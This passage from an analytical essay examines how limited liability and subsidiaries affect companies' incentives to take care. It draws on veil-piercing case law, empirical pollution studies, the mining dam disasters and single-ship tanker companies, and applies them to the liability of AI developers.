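Developers can pay for many very large harms, so a shield against catastrophic claims would weaken their financial incentive to prevent those harms. Without a shield, a developer that can pay $400 billion has a financial reason to count all of a $10 billion harm, but only 8% of a $5 trillion harm. A complete shield would remove that reason in both cases. In proportion to the harm, a shield therefore weakens the incentive most where the developer could have paid in full.

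In Baker's model, even the 8% is enough to make the company cut the chance of the attack by 78%. A shielded company with no other reason to take care would not do so. Real companies would have other reasons, such as the risk of losing their customers or their permission to operate.

A bill introduced in Illinois in February 2026 would shield AI developers from liability for many harms that a rich developer could afford to pay for. Under the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), a developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly, so a merely negligent developer would owe nothing for them. The shield would start at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms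 from mass casualty liability*. A developer that could pay $400 billion could cover that much property damage 400 times over. The bill went back to the state senate's Assignments committee on 22 May 2026 (BillTrack50, 2026).

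## When will a court make a parent company pay for its subsidiary?

American courts usually treat a subsidiary as a separate company, and make the parent pay for it ("piercing the corporate veil") only when the parent has abused that separation. A parent can also be liable for its own wrongdoing, even if it has kept the two companies separate.

### Why the law protects owners

Limited liability lets people invest in companies they do not run. Someone with a few shares in each of 50 companies cannot check how carefully all of them are managed, and might not buy the shares if they could lose their house over any one company's debts. Carney (1998) concludes in *Limited Liability* that the rule's main advantage is that it encourages such passive investors to fund risky businesses. Limited liability also makes shares easier to trade. If shareholders owed the company's debts, a share would be worth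 less to a rich buyer, who would have more to lose. Still, economies have worked without full protection. Until 1931, California made shareholders pay a proportionate part of their companies' debts.

The arguments for limited liability are weaker when one company owns all of another. Nobody trades the subsidiary's shares, and the parent usually helps to manage the business. If a court makes the parent pay, the parent's own shareholders still cannot lose more than they invested. The legal scholar Phillip Blumberg therefore proposed treating a corporate group as a single entity that owes all its members' debts. He accepted that limited liability might usefully encourage a conglomerate to try an unrelated business, but he saw no such justification when a company merely splits up or extends its existing business.

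Defenders of the rule reply that the parent's shareholders do lose when the parent pays, because their shares fall in value, and that companies invest more if they can separate the risks of different projects. In *Domination of a Subsidiary by a Parent*, Rands sides with the defenders but concedes that neither side has much data. He suspects that scholars on both sides are following their intuition and politics.

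### The veil-piercing test

Many American courts use a test that dates from the 1930s. The victim must prove that the parent completely dominated the subsidiary in the matter at issue, that it used this control to commit a fraud or another wrong, and that this misuse caused the victim's loss. Some states have no separate causation requirement. California courts word the test differently, but according to Rands it is practically the same.

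Domination requires much more than ownership. A parent can normally choose the subsidiary's directors, set general policy and approve large purchases without losing its protection. In a case about pollution in New Bedford Harbor, the parent also collected the subsidiary's cash in a central system and required regular financial reports. The court refused to pierce the veil, partly because the subsidiary was worth $17 million, made its own budgets and hired its own staff. In another case, the court found domination where the parent had sole control of the subsidiary's bank account, gave the subsidiary no say in its purchases, and arranged its insurance and advertising without consulting it.

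Even if a parent completely dominates its subsidiary, a court will not make it pay unless it misused that control. Typical examples of misuse are deceiving creditors, breaking a statute or stripping the subsidiary of its assets. If the parent had emptied the bank account of the company behind the booking assistant, the fitness studio could argue that this was why it could not collect.

The test remains hard to pass. In *Cortlandt Street Recovery Corp. v. Bonderman* (December 2025), the New York Court of Appeals considered a claim that private equity owners had used a refinancing to drain a telecoms group at its lenders' expense. The court found no evidence of either domination or a resulting wrong. Unlike accident victims, the lenders had been warned of the risk. Chief Judge Wilson noted in a concurring opinion that the offering document told them where the money would go and that the group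 might be unable to repay.

### How little capital is too little?

When deciding whether a parent has misused the company form, courts consider whether it gave its subsidiary hardly any money. *River Pointe Homeowners Association, Inc. v. Pulte Homes of NJ*, a 2026 opinion of the Superior Court of New Jersey, describes capital as inadequate when it is very small relative to the nature of the business and its risks. Courts generally look at the capital the company had when it was formed, so a company that starts with enough money and later loses it is not undercapitalised in this sense.

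The date at which a court assesses a subsidiary's capital could matter if the subsidiary's products quickly become more powerful. A subsidiary might start with enough money to cover the mistakes of a simple chatbot and later sell agents that can do far more damage. If the court considered only whether the subsidiary had enough money when it was formed, its capital would still count as adequate.

The corporate law scholar Robert Clark, whom Rands quotes, reviewed the cases and found that courts "very rarely, if at all" held owners liable solely because their company had too little capital. Insurance can also make up for a lack of capital, as it did for a trucking subsidiary in *Radaszewski v. Telecom Corp.* (1992).

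### A taxi fleet in ten companies

The best-known illustration is the New York Court of Appeals' *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966). A taxi owned by Seon Cab Corporation ran over John Walkovszky and severely injured him. Seon was one of ten companies in which William Carlton allegedly held shares. Each company had two cabs and apparently carried only the legal minimum of $10,000 of insurance per cab. Walkovszky said the companies shared financing, supplies, repairs, employees and garages, and were really one business.

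Walkovszky sued all ten companies and their shareholders. By five votes to two, the court dismissed the claim against Carlton but let Walkovszky amend it. Judge Fuld reasoned that if the companies were really one business, the whole business might have to pay for the accident. Carlton himself still would not have to pay, because limited liability would have protected him even if one company had owned all the cabs. To make Carlton pay personally, Walkovszky had to show that Carlton was running the fleet as a personal business, for example by moving personal funds in and out of the companies whenever it was convenient.

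Fuld also held that Carlton was not liable merely because the companies had too little money and insurance. Otherwise, thousands of drivers who each owned a single cab through a company and carried the minimum insurance would also have been exposed to personal liability. The court thought the legislature should raise that minimum if it was too low to protect the public.

Judge Keating, dissenting, thought the legislature had set the minimum insurance for people who could not afford more, and had never meant it to protect a profitable fleet. He argued that the owners had deliberately given the companies too little capital and drained their income to avoid paying for accidents that were bound to happen. The companies' only assets were their cabs, which were apparently mortgaged, and creditors could not reach the valuable taxi licences. Keating would have made shareholders who took part in the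 business pay if its capital could not cover the accidents that were certain to occur, but would have spared owners whose companies could not afford more insurance or had fallen on hard times.

Keating cited a California case in which a girl drowned in a public swimming pool. The company that ran the pool had never had any substantial assets, and the court held one of its organisers personally liable. He also cited an earlier taxi case, the New York Supreme Court's *Teller v. Clear Service Co* (1958), in which the owners had formed 150 companies. Victims could collect compensation only from a small bond and the two cabs of the company that had injured them.

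Under the majority's approach, the fleet's owners stood to lose little beyond two mortgaged cabs, however serious the crash. Victims could effectively count on only the minimum insurance the law required. A law that set a low insurance minimum for AI companies could have the same result if courts reasoned as Fuld did.

Walkovszky amended his claim to allege that Carlton and the other owners were running the fleet as individuals. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1968), the New York Appellate Division let the amended claim proceed by four votes to one, without deciding whether the new allegations were true.

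### When the parent itself did wrong

The US Supreme Court distinguished a subsidiary's wrongdoing from its parent's in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). In 1965, CPC International set up a subsidiary to buy a chemical plant near Muskegon, Michigan. The subsidiary polluted the site for years before CPC sold it, and the next owner went bankrupt. Inspectors then found thousands of leaking and exploding drums of waste. The federal government sued CPC and others for the clean-up costs under CERCLA, a 1980 law that makes the owners and operators of polluting facilities pay.

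The court unanimously held that controlling a subsidiary does not make a parent liable for these costs unless there are grounds for piercing the corporate veil. But a parent that itself operates the facility is directly liable. To count as an operator, it must manage or carry out work specifically related to the pollution, such as waste disposal or decisions about complying with environmental rules.

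This distinction is hard to apply when the same people work for both companies. Courts generally presume that directors who serve both are acting for the subsidiary when they make its decisions. In *Bestfoods*, however, someone who worked only for CPC played a conspicuous part in dealing with the plant's toxic risks. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower courts to decide whether this made CPC an operator.

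Under ordinary tort law, a parent can also be liable for doing safety work badly. Rands describes cases where a parent inspected a subsidiary's premises, found unsafe conditions and did not fix them.

English courts ask whether the parent owed the victim a duty of care. In *Chandler v. Cape* (2012), a former employee of a Cape subsidiary sued the parent over his exposure to asbestos. Cape employed a group-wide medical adviser who must have known about the risks. The Court of Appeal held that Cape had a duty to advise the subsidiary on a safe system of work. *Developments in Parent Company Liability* (Sheehan, 2019) says the court based that duty on Cape's failure to act or give advice, not on anything specific it had done.

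In the UK Supreme Court case *Vedanta Resources PLC and another v Lungowe and others* (2019), about 1,826 Zambian villagers sued both the company that ran a copper mine and its British parent, Vedanta, over toxic emissions they said the mine had released. Owning a subsidiary does not in itself create a duty to the people it harms. White & Case's *Supreme Court finds UK-domiciled parent company may owe duty of care* explains that the duty depends on how far, and in what way, the parent took over, supervised or advised the relevant operations. Regulation Tomorrow's *UK Supreme Court clarifies issues on parent company liability* (2019) reports that the court also rejected the argument that the villagers were asking for a new kind of liability and said that ordinary negligence principles applied.

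The ruling only allowed the case to proceed in England, so it did not establish that Vedanta had been negligent. Vedanta and its subsidiary later settled with more than 2,500 villagers, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Vedanta Resources PLC and another v Lungowe and others*.

### How often do courts pierce the veil?

The law professor Robert Thompson published the first large count of American veil-piercing decisions in 1991. Rands reports that 637 of the cases involved corporate groups, and courts pierced the veil in 237 of them, or 37%. When courts found domination and control, they pierced the veil in 57% of cases, a figure that includes cases against individual owners.

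Thompson also found that courts pierced the veil more often in contract cases than in tort cases. This was surprising, because a bank can check a subsidiary's finances or ask the parent for a guarantee before it lends, while a pedestrian hit by a taxi has no chance to do either. Peter Oh's 2010 study of 2,908 cases found instead that tort victims succeeded more often. The two studies therefore give no firm basis for saying that courts favour either group.

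The success rates also don't show how likely a parent is to pay after an accident. Victims with weak claims may never sue, which raises the success rate among decided cases, and parents with weak defences may settle, which lowers it. In *River Pointe*, homeowners sued a group of housebuilding companies in 2017 over alleged construction defects. The parent agreed to pay any final judgment against its subsidiaries, so the Superior Court of New Jersey saw no reason to continue the veil-piercing inquiry. The homeowners got what piercing the veil would have given them, but a count of successful veil-piercing cases would not include this case.

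Planning by parent companies also distorts the sample. A parent with good lawyers can give its subsidiary some capital, keep separate accounts and hold proper board meetings. Victims are then less likely to sue the parent, and lawsuits they never bring don't appear in a study of court decisions.

### Does the law reward parents for ignoring safety?

If control can make a parent company liable, staying out of its subsidiary's safety decisions may protect it in court. Rands quotes a lawyer who published advice to parent companies not to let their officials direct a subsidiary's safety operations. The lawyer also advised them to keep any inspections brief and not to let the subsidiary's employees learn of them.

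Companies have seen that claiming control over a subsidiary can help the people suing them. After the 1984 gas disaster in Bhopal, India, Union Carbide said that its American headquarters set safety standards for its Indian subsidiary. A lawyer suing the company for $20 billion told the *Wall Street Journal* that he was delighted by its statements.

An example shows how strong this incentive could be. Suppose a subsidiary with $2 million has a 2% chance each year of causing a $50 million accident. The parent could cut that chance to 1% by supervising the subsidiary closely, which would cost $100,000 a year and prevent $500,000 a year of expected harm. But suppose supervision also raises the chance that a court would make the parent pay the $48 million that the subsidiary couldn't, from 10% to 50%.

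| What the parent does | Chance of an accident | Chance that the parent must pay the rest | Group's expected yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays away | 2% | 10% | $136,000 |
| Supervises | 1% | 50% | $360,000 |
| Stays away, but courts punish neglect equally | 2% | 50% | $520,000 |

The parent saves $224,000 a year by not supervising, although supervision would halve the risk. If courts were just as likely to make a neglectful parent pay as a supervising one, supervision would save the parent $160,000 a year instead. With these numbers, any chance of liability for neglect above one in three would be enough to make the parent supervise.

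The 10% and 50% are invented, and real courts may not penalise supervision so heavily. Blumberg found that courts discuss control at length but usually decide cases on other grounds. A parent that supervises carefully and gives its subsidiary enough money has not misused its control, so a court has little reason to pierce the veil. Careful supervision also helps the parent's defence if it is accused of negligence itself. The lawyers' advice shows that some parents were told to stay away, but not how many did or whether accidents increased as a result.

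*Bestfoods* changed the incentive for polluting companies but did not remove it. A parent can set a subsidiary's budget and exercise normal oversight without becoming an operator. But if it takes over decisions about hazardous waste, it may owe the clean-up costs even if it makes those decisions carefully. A parent therefore risks liability by doing work that could prevent pollution.

Rands would solve the problem by no longer treating control as a reason to pierce the veil. To keep its protection, a parent would have to give the subsidiary enough capital, leave its assets alone and run it as a business that could realistically make a profit. The parent could then send in safety inspectors without losing that protection.

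Under English law, a parent can also be liable for what it fails to do. In *Chandler*, the parent knew about a danger and did not give the advice it should have. Ashfords' *When may a parent company be liable* notes that, after *Vedanta*, a parent may also be liable if it claims to supervise its subsidiaries but doesn't. Such a parent can't protect itself by publishing a safety policy and then ignoring it.

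A parent that neither claims to supervise its subsidiary nor intervenes in it may owe no duty under *Vedanta*. A developer that trains a model for its subsidiary to sell could not stay out of safety entirely, because it has already decided how to train and test the model. But it could leave the subsidiary to monitor customers, and fear of liability might give it a reason to do so.

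## Do chemical and mining companies take less care behind a subsidiary?

The *Bestfoods* ruling gave some American parent companies more protection from their subsidiaries' clean-up costs. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2020) used the ruling to test whether subsidiaries pollute more when their parents face less liability. They found that toxic emissions into the ground rose by 5–9% at plants whose parents gained protection, and that those plants did less to reduce their waste. Later work casts doubt on the emissions figure but does not challenge the finding about waste reduction.

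### A ruling that changed the law in some states

Clean-ups that the federal government prioritizes cost $43 million on average, enough to bankrupt many subsidiaries. CERCLA does not say when a parent company counts as the "operator" of a polluted site, and before 1998 federal appeals courts used three different tests to decide whether the parent had to pay.

| Test | When a parent had to pay as operator | Federal circuits | Share of plants studied |
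|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to control | It had the power to control the subsidiary's activities | 4th, 8th, 9th | 28.5% |
| Actual control | The subsidiary did not act independently, for example because the parent helped to run it from day to day | 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 11th | 22% |
| Veil-piercing | A court had grounds to pierce the corporate veil | 5th, 6th, 7th, 10th | 49.5% |

A parent can usually control its subsidiary, so the ability-to-control test exposed nearly all parents to liability. The Supreme Court rejected both control tests, which gave parents more protection in seven circuits, while parents in the other four already had it. The government usually sues where the plant is, so a company could gain new protection for its plant in California but not for one in Texas.

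Akey and Appel used difference-in-differences, which here means comparing how emissions changed at the two sets of plants. Suppose emissions fall from 100 tonnes to 97 at plants whose parents gained protection, and from 100 tonnes to 90 at the others. Better technology might explain why both fell, but emissions fell by 7 tonnes less where parents gained protection. Those 7 tonnes are the estimated effect of the ruling. This estimate assumes that, without the ruling, emissions would have changed by the same amount at both sets of plants. Nobody can test that directly, but the gap in emissions between the two sets was fairly steady in the years before the ruling.

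In their main estimates, Akey and Appel compared plants with the same parent and allowed for changes that affected a particular chemical everywhere, so a parent's financial troubles or a new rule about one chemical should not distort the result much.

The emissions data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, in which American plants report how many pounds of each listed chemical they release. The study covered 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003, with an average of 2.8 plants each. Akey and Appel focused on releases into the ground, such as landfill and spills, because CERCLA clean-ups deal mainly with contaminated land. The government fines plants for false reports but not for high emissions, so they have limited reason to lie.

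### Fewer improvements, same production

The clearest evidence about care comes from changes to the production process that reduce waste, such as modifying equipment or controlling a chemical reaction better. In an average year, plants reported such a change for about 5% of the chemicals they used. After the ruling, the share fell by a little under one percentage point, or about 16%, at plants whose parents gained protection. Some of Akey and Appel's estimates put the drop as high as 35%, and it was larger where the parent was a listed company. Plants' use of cheaper measures, such as better record keeping and maintenance schedules, did not change.

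Akey and Appel found no clear change in the plants' production or number of employees, so the extra pollution does not seem to come from higher production, which would not necessarily mean less care. They suggest that the costs of clean-up and waste-reducing equipment are mostly fixed, so they do not affect how much a plant chooses to make.

A parent's protection matters only if the subsidiary cannot pay for the clean-up itself. Akey and Appel therefore divided the plants by how promptly they had paid their suppliers in the year before the ruling. The extra emissions and the drop in process improvements came from the slow payers, while emissions did not rise among the prompt payers. Shavell's theory predicts this difference, which would be hard to explain if the whole pattern were a regional coincidence.

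The estimated effect on emissions was about three times as large for parent companies closer to financial distress, and more than four times as large for parents that were already paying for clean-ups elsewhere. A company short of cash may prefer to spend it on something more urgent than preventing a clean-up bill it might never have to pay. These groups of companies also differed in other ways, so Akey and Appel advise caution in comparing them.

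The ruling may also have led parents to keep less money in their subsidiaries. The share of plants with a high-risk credit score rose by about one percentage point, from an average of 4.3%. Akey and Appel found no clear increase in closures, but closures were so rare that they might have missed an increase.

Investors seem to have valued the protection. Around the time of the Supreme Court's hearing, shares in companies with many affected plants rose by about 1% more than shares in other companies. Investors did not react to the decision itself, perhaps because they could already tell the result from the judges' questions.

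### Did total pollution rise?

The 5–9% figure is based on a logarithmic scale, so it does not mean that plants put 5–9% more pounds of chemicals into the ground. Most plants reported no ground emissions at all, and zero has no logarithm, so Akey and Appel added one pound to every plant's emissions before taking logs. On their scale, a plant that goes from zero to 10 pounds counts for 25 times as much as a plant that goes from 1 million pounds to 1.1 million.

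Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022), in *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance*, show that this common technique can get even the direction of an effect wrong. They repeated the simplest of Akey and Appel's estimates on the same data with a Poisson regression, which can handle zeros without adding anything. The estimated 5% rise became a 5% fall, with a margin of error running from a fall of about 27% to a rise of about 25%. The new estimate does not rule out the original one, but it means that nobody can be confident that total ground pollution went up.

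The finding about process improvements does not have this problem, because a plant either reports an improvement or doesn't. Neither does the finding about whether a plant put a given chemical into the ground at all. The probability that it did rose by about three percentage points among subsidiaries of listed companies. Cohn and colleagues did not re-examine either result. The study is therefore better evidence that protected companies did less to prevent pollution than of how much pollution increased as a result.

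### Other explanations

Akey and Appel tested other explanations for the rise in pollution. Emissions did not rise at plants without a parent company in the affected states, which suggests that the cause was not some local event. The results were similar when they compared only neighbouring states or left out any one circuit. Emissions into air and water, which CERCLA clean-ups largely ignore, did not clearly change. Parents also do not seem to have just moved chemicals between plants, because emissions still rose when Akey and Appel added up each parent's use of a chemical across all its plants.

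However, the two sets of plants already differed before the ruling. In 1997, plants in the circuits with the broader tests reported process improvements for 7.7% of their chemicals, compared with 6.1% elsewhere. Fear of liability may have made the plants in those circuits more careful, which would support the theory. But they may also have been running out of easy improvements, in which case some of the later drop would have happened without the ruling.

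*Bestfoods* also changed liability for the comparison group. Where courts had used only the veil-piercing test, it made parents liable if they ran the polluting facility themselves. Some of the gap could therefore come from these parents taking more care in response. That would still be evidence that liability affects care, but the effect of protection alone would be smaller than estimated.

Parents may also have withdrawn from decisions about waste to avoid being treated as operators. The ruling gave them the most reason to withdraw in circuits that had used the ability-to-control test, where staying out of such decisions had not protected them before. If withdrawal were the main cause, emissions should have risen most in those circuits. Akey and Appel found similar rises under both old control tests, which is evidence against this explanation but does not rule it out.

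The protected parents still had reasons to limit pollution. Other federal rules governed how operating plants disposed of their waste, and a solvent subsidiary had to pay for its own clean-ups. The study measures the effect of adding some protection to what parents already had, so complete protection could have a larger effect.

### Moving the dangerous work elsewhere

A company that fears liability can also leave dangerous work to a smaller firm. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), the economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins studied industries that exposed workers to cancer-causing substances. Cancer can take decades to appear, and a small firm may have closed by then. Ringleb and Wiggins estimated that attempts to avoid liability had increased the number of small companies in the United States by about a fifth between 1967 and 1980.

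Ringleb and Wiggins counted companies but did not measure how safely they worked. Their result suggests that liability changes who does dangerous work, and the judgment-proof theory predicts that the new firms would take less care. But a specialist might also handle a dangerous substance better than a large company that uses it occasionally. Small firms can also have other advantages in these industries, such as lighter regulation.

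Large groups can keep dangerous work but put more subsidiaries between it and the parent. Juyoung Lee and Pratima Bansal studied 7,400 business sites belonging to the 67 largest American chemical groups. Only 6% of the sites did highly polluting work, and most of these were several layers below the parent, according to the Strategic Management Society, whose journal published the study. Each additional layer was associated with 39% higher toxic emissions.

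This does not show that the distant plants were run carelessly. Even a careful company pollutes more by making chlorine than by running a sales office. A group may also have acquired its factories by buying the companies that owned them, which would put the factories lower in the structure without any plan to avoid liability.

Lee and Bansal's comparison of parent companies in different states is more suggestive. Where the parent's home state had weak environmental rules, a highly polluting site was about as likely to belong to the parent as to a distant subsidiary. Where the rules were strict, the likelihood of owning such a site rose with each step away from the parent. Acquisitions alone would not obviously produce that difference. The difference suggests that some groups chose their structure partly for liability protection, but it does not show whether they then ran the plants less carefully.

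### How a mine's clean-up bill reaches a company that cannot pay it

Mining companies have much longer to escape their liabilities. Water can carry acid and metals out of waste rock for decades after a mine closes, and the company that dug the mine may have sold it long before.

Suppose a mining group opening a coal mine could spend $3 million on storing the waste rock safely. If it doesn't, someone will have to spend $20 million treating polluted water in 25 years. At 5% interest, that bill is worth about $5.9 million today, so a group that expected to pay it would store the rock safely.

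The group puts the mine into a subsidiary, which holds the permit and the duty to clean up. The subsidiary pays its profits to the parent each year instead of saving them for the clean-up. When the best coal has gone, the group sells the subsidiary or spins it off as an independent company by giving the subsidiary's shares to the group's own shareholders.

Selling a mine doesn't necessarily reduce care if the buyer will be able to pay the later liability. Such a buyer would offer $5.9 million less for a mine with badly stored rock, so the group would still gain by spending the $3 million to store it properly. A buyer that expects to be bankrupt in 25 years has no reason to ask for that discount.

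States try to prevent this by requiring a bond, which is money or an insurer's guarantee that the state can claim if the company does not clean up. Suppose the bond is only $4 million. The weak buyer expects to lose only that much, so it deducts about $1.2 million from its offer. Safe storage is now worth $1.2 million to the group but costs $3 million, so the group doesn't pay for it. When the buyer goes bankrupt, the state collects $4 million and has to pay the other $16 million itself.

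A bond of $20 million would restore the full discount, and a study of drilling bonds in Texas suggests bonds can make companies more careful. But real bonds are often much too small. Since 1977, federal law has required coal companies to restore the land they mine, yet West Virginia caps their bonds at $5,000 an acre. A state fund, financed by a tax on each ton of coal, is supposed to cover the rest of the cost. A company's bond therefore depends much more on the size of its mine than on the damage the mine is likely to do.

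### From Peabody to an empty company

Several large mines in West Virginia passed through most of these steps. In 2007, Peabody Energy, then the largest American coal company, spun off some of its mines as Patriot Coal. The next year, Patriot bought Magnum, which held mines that Peabody's rival Arch Coal had sold. The miners' union complained that Peabody had given Patriot just over a tenth of its assets but about 40% of its health-care obligations to retired miners. Peabody replied that Patriot had started with little debt and that its market value had more than quadrupled within a year.

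Patriot went bankrupt in 2012 and again in 2015. Another coal company bought the more valuable mines, and many of the remaining mining permits went to a small company called ERP Environmental Fund. By March 2020, ERP had run out of money and laid off its workers. It held more than 100 permits, backed by about $115 million in bonds, most of them from a single insurer. State regulators told a court that taking over all the sites would overwhelm the clean-up fund, and asked the court to appoint someone else to manage them.

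The companies that had earned money from these mines were no longer responsible for most of the clean-up, and the company that was responsible could not afford it. It is much less clear whether the original owners had mined less carefully because of this, since they would have had to expect years in advance that they could pass the costs on. Peabody may have spun off Patriot for ordinary business reasons, and coal prices fell sharply afterwards as power stations switched to gas. Showing an effect on care would require comparing how Peabody and Arch ran the mines they later gave up with how they ran similar mines they kept.

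ERP's own neglect is easier to explain. A company without money or workers cannot treat polluted water, whatever its incentives are.

### The Buffalo Creek flood

On 26 February 1972, a dam made of coal waste collapsed above Buffalo Creek in West Virginia. The flood killed 125 people and left about 4,000 homeless. The dam belonged to the Buffalo Mining Company, which the much larger Pittston Company had bought in 1970.

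About 600 survivors sued Pittston rather than its subsidiary, Buffalo Mining. Pittston argued that it was only a shareholder and that the survivors should be suing the subsidiary. Gerald Stern, their lead lawyer, describes in *The Buffalo Creek Disaster* (1976) how his team tried to show that Pittston was responsible in its own right. In 1974, Pittston settled for $13.5 million, or a little over $20,000 per survivor before legal fees. West Virginia, which had sued for $100 million, settled for $1 million in 1977.

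Pittston still paid the survivors, although its argument may have helped keep the settlement low. No jury decided whether the separation between the companies would have protected it.

The dam was plainly unsafe. Buffalo Mining had piled mine waste on soft sludge, without an adequate spillway to drain heavy rain. But work on the dam began before Pittston bought the company, so Pittston's limited liability cannot explain the original design. Pittston then owned the company for nearly two years without making the dam safe. It might have relied on limited liability or failed to understand the danger, and we cannot tell which from the flood alone.

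### The Mariana dam and BHP

Another mining waste dam collapsed near Mariana in Brazil on 5 November 2015. The collapse released more than 40 million cubic metres of iron ore waste, killed 19 people and polluted the River Doce for over 600 kilometres, down to the Atlantic. The Brazilian company Samarco owned and operated the dam. Vale and BHP, two of the world's largest mining companies, each owned half of Samarco. BHP held its half through a chain of subsidiaries.

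More than 600,000 people, businesses, towns and other organisations sued BHP's parent companies in London. On 14 November 2025, the High Court found BHP liable. The judge applied Brazilian law, as both sides had agreed, so the ruling does not extend what the UK Supreme Court said about parent companies in *Vedanta*.

The judge, Mrs Justice O'Farrell, found BHP liable for two reasons. Brazilian environmental law makes polluters strictly liable, including companies only indirectly responsible for the activity that did the damage. BHP and Samarco were separate companies, but the judge found that BHP had shared control of Samarco and acted as one of its directing minds, as Linklaters' *English court finds BHP liable for Brazilian dam collapse* explains. She also found BHP at fault under Brazil's Civil Code. BHP had taken on part of the management of Samarco's risks and had audited the company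 since at least 2013, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson.

The claimants lost on a third argument, based on controlling shareholders' duties under Brazilian company law. O'Farrell (2026), in *Município De Mariana v BHP Group (UK) Ltd & Anor*, notes that this did not change the outcome, since they had already won on other grounds. As with CPC in *Bestfoods*, the parent's liability depended on its own part in the dangerous activity.

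BHP tried to appeal, mainly on the ground that the judge had not engaged with its case. The Court of Appeal refused permission on 6 May 2026. In the ruling, *Municipio de Mariana & Ors v BHP Group (UK) Ltd & Anor*, Fraser (2026) explained that English courts treat foreign law as a question of fact, and that appeal judges rarely overturn a trial judge's findings of fact. Solicitors Journal's *Município de Mariana v BHP* reports that only a dispute about interest on legal costs could go forward.

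The court has not yet decided how much BHP owes, and the trial on compensation will run from late 2027 into 2028. Law360's *Pogust-BGI Dispute Threatens £36B Dam Trial Prep, BHP Says* reports BHP's complaint that a fight between two law firms over control of the £36 billion claim has disrupted preparations. By the time of the trial, some victims will have waited more than 12 years for the English courts, though they have had other sources of compensation. Although Samarco is a separate company, its owners, Vale and BHP's Brazilian subsidiary, joined it in a settlement with the Brazilian authorities in October 2024. The settlement was for 170 billion reais, or about $30 billion, including money they had already spent.

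The judgment contains much better evidence about care than is available for most disasters. O'Farrell found that the collapse was foreseeable. Samarco had kept raising the dam despite cracks, leaks and signs that the waste was saturated with water. The Law Gazette quotes her conclusion that it was "imprudent to continue to raise the dam" without a proper written analysis of its stability. She thought it inconceivable that anyone would have kept raising it after seeing such an analysis.

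That proves carelessness, but not that limited liability caused it. Brazil's strict rules on polluters already applied while Samarco was raising the dam, and Samarco's owners could afford to pay for enormous damage. They may have expected the corporate structure to protect them, or they may have underestimated the danger. BHP was also auditing Samarco's risks for at least two years before the collapse, so it had not stayed out of safety decisions to avoid liability for them.

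## What have single-ship companies done to safety at sea?

Shipping groups commonly put each ship into its own company, much as the New York taxi owners put every two cabs into one company. Suppose a group has ten tankers worth $40 million each, and one of them causes a $300 million oil spill. The victims could claim against $400 million of ships if one company owned the whole fleet, but when each tanker has its own company, they can claim only against the tanker that caused the spill, which may have sunk.

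*The Limits of Coase* (Franks, Seth and colleagues, 2021) found that 86% of the shipowning subsidiaries it studied held only one vessel. Groups have ordinary financial reasons for this. A bank that lends against one ship doesn't want to compete with lenders to the group's other ships, and the group doesn't want to lose the rest of its fleet if it defaults on one loan.

The company that owns the ship often hires a separate manager to find the crew and maintain the ship. The manager then makes many of the safety decisions but may have few assets, and the owner may know little about the ship's condition.

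Owners can also choose which country registers the ship. In 2020, 73% of the world's fleet by tonnage sailed under the flag of a country other than the owner's. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands accounted for 44% of registrations but only 0.3% of ownership. The country of registration, called the flag state, sets conditions on safety, crews and insurance, and Franks and colleagues note that some flag states set low standards or tolerate bad ships. Ports can also inspect foreign ships, but owners have some freedom to choose ports with lax enforcement.

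### Caps, channelling and insurance

The law often shields even a company's only ship from claims. An American statute of 1851 lets a shipowner cap its liability at the value of the ship and its freight charges (McKaig, 1990, *Liability for Oil Tanker Spills*). Courts value the ship after the accident, so the worse the damage to the ship, the lower the cap. When the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off England in 1967, American law could have capped its owner's liability at $50, the value of a surviving lifeboat.

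An owner loses the cap if the accident happened with its "privity or knowledge", which broadly means that the people running the company knew or should have known about the problem. The cap therefore protects an owner from its crew's mistakes more than from its own.

The Torrey Canyon spill led to an international convention in 1969, which the United States did not join. The convention makes a tanker's owner strictly liable for oil pollution, caps what the owner owes and directs claims to the owner, often barring them against anyone else involved. A separate fund, financed by companies that receive oil, compensates victims for some of the damage above the cap.

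Faure and Wang's *Economic Analysis of Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2006) applies Coase's argument to this arrangement. If the shipowner paid for all the harm, it would make little difference whether the shipowner or the cargo's owner was liable. But a shipowner who is insolvent or whose liability is capped does not pay for all of it. An oil company shielded from liability by channelling then has little financial reason to avoid a cheap, badly maintained tanker. Its contributions to the compensation fund depend on how much oil it receives, not on which ships it hires.

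Compulsory insurance restores part of the incentive to run ships safely. *Liability and Organizational Choice* (Brooks 2002) reports that about 97% of tanker owners got their insurance guarantees from P&I clubs, which are associations whose shipowner members insure one another. It also reports that the clubs set premiums partly by the ship's age and the owner's reputation. A careless owner may therefore pay more, if the club can tell that it is careless.

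However, the incentive stops at the insured amount. Under rules that Congress passed in 1990, a tanker of 100,000 tons needed $120 million of insurance cover. Exxon had to spend about $2 billion to restore the environment after its tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Alaska in 1989.

### The prediction of 1990

The Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act, which became law on 18 August 1990. It raised the limit on a tanker owner's liability from $150 to $1,200 per ton, and removed the limit if a breach of federal safety rules caused the spill. It also let states impose their own liability laws, and about 20 of them made liability unlimited.

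The federal act made the ship's owner and operator liable, but not the cargo's owner. Some states went further. Florida made the cargo's owner pay any clean-up costs that the shipowner didn't, unless the ship met the state's insurance requirements. Florida's rule resembles the residual liability that Hay and Spier recommend for manufacturers whose customers cannot pay.

Tanker owners told Congress that unlimited liability would drive out large, responsible carriers and leave the trade to single-ship companies with few assets. President Bush raised a similar concern when he signed the act. A year later, *U.S. Oil Spill Law to Cause Growing Tanker Problem* (Price, 1991) reported that some owners were dividing their fleets into one-ship companies and others were transferring ownership of their cargoes to foreign firms. One entrepreneur offered to take on the liability for 10 cents a barrel by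 buying refiners' oil before it sailed and owning it until it reached them.

The judgment-proof theory also suggests that higher damages will lead rich companies to outsource dangerous work to firms with few assets.

### When does it pay to hire a carrier that cannot pay?

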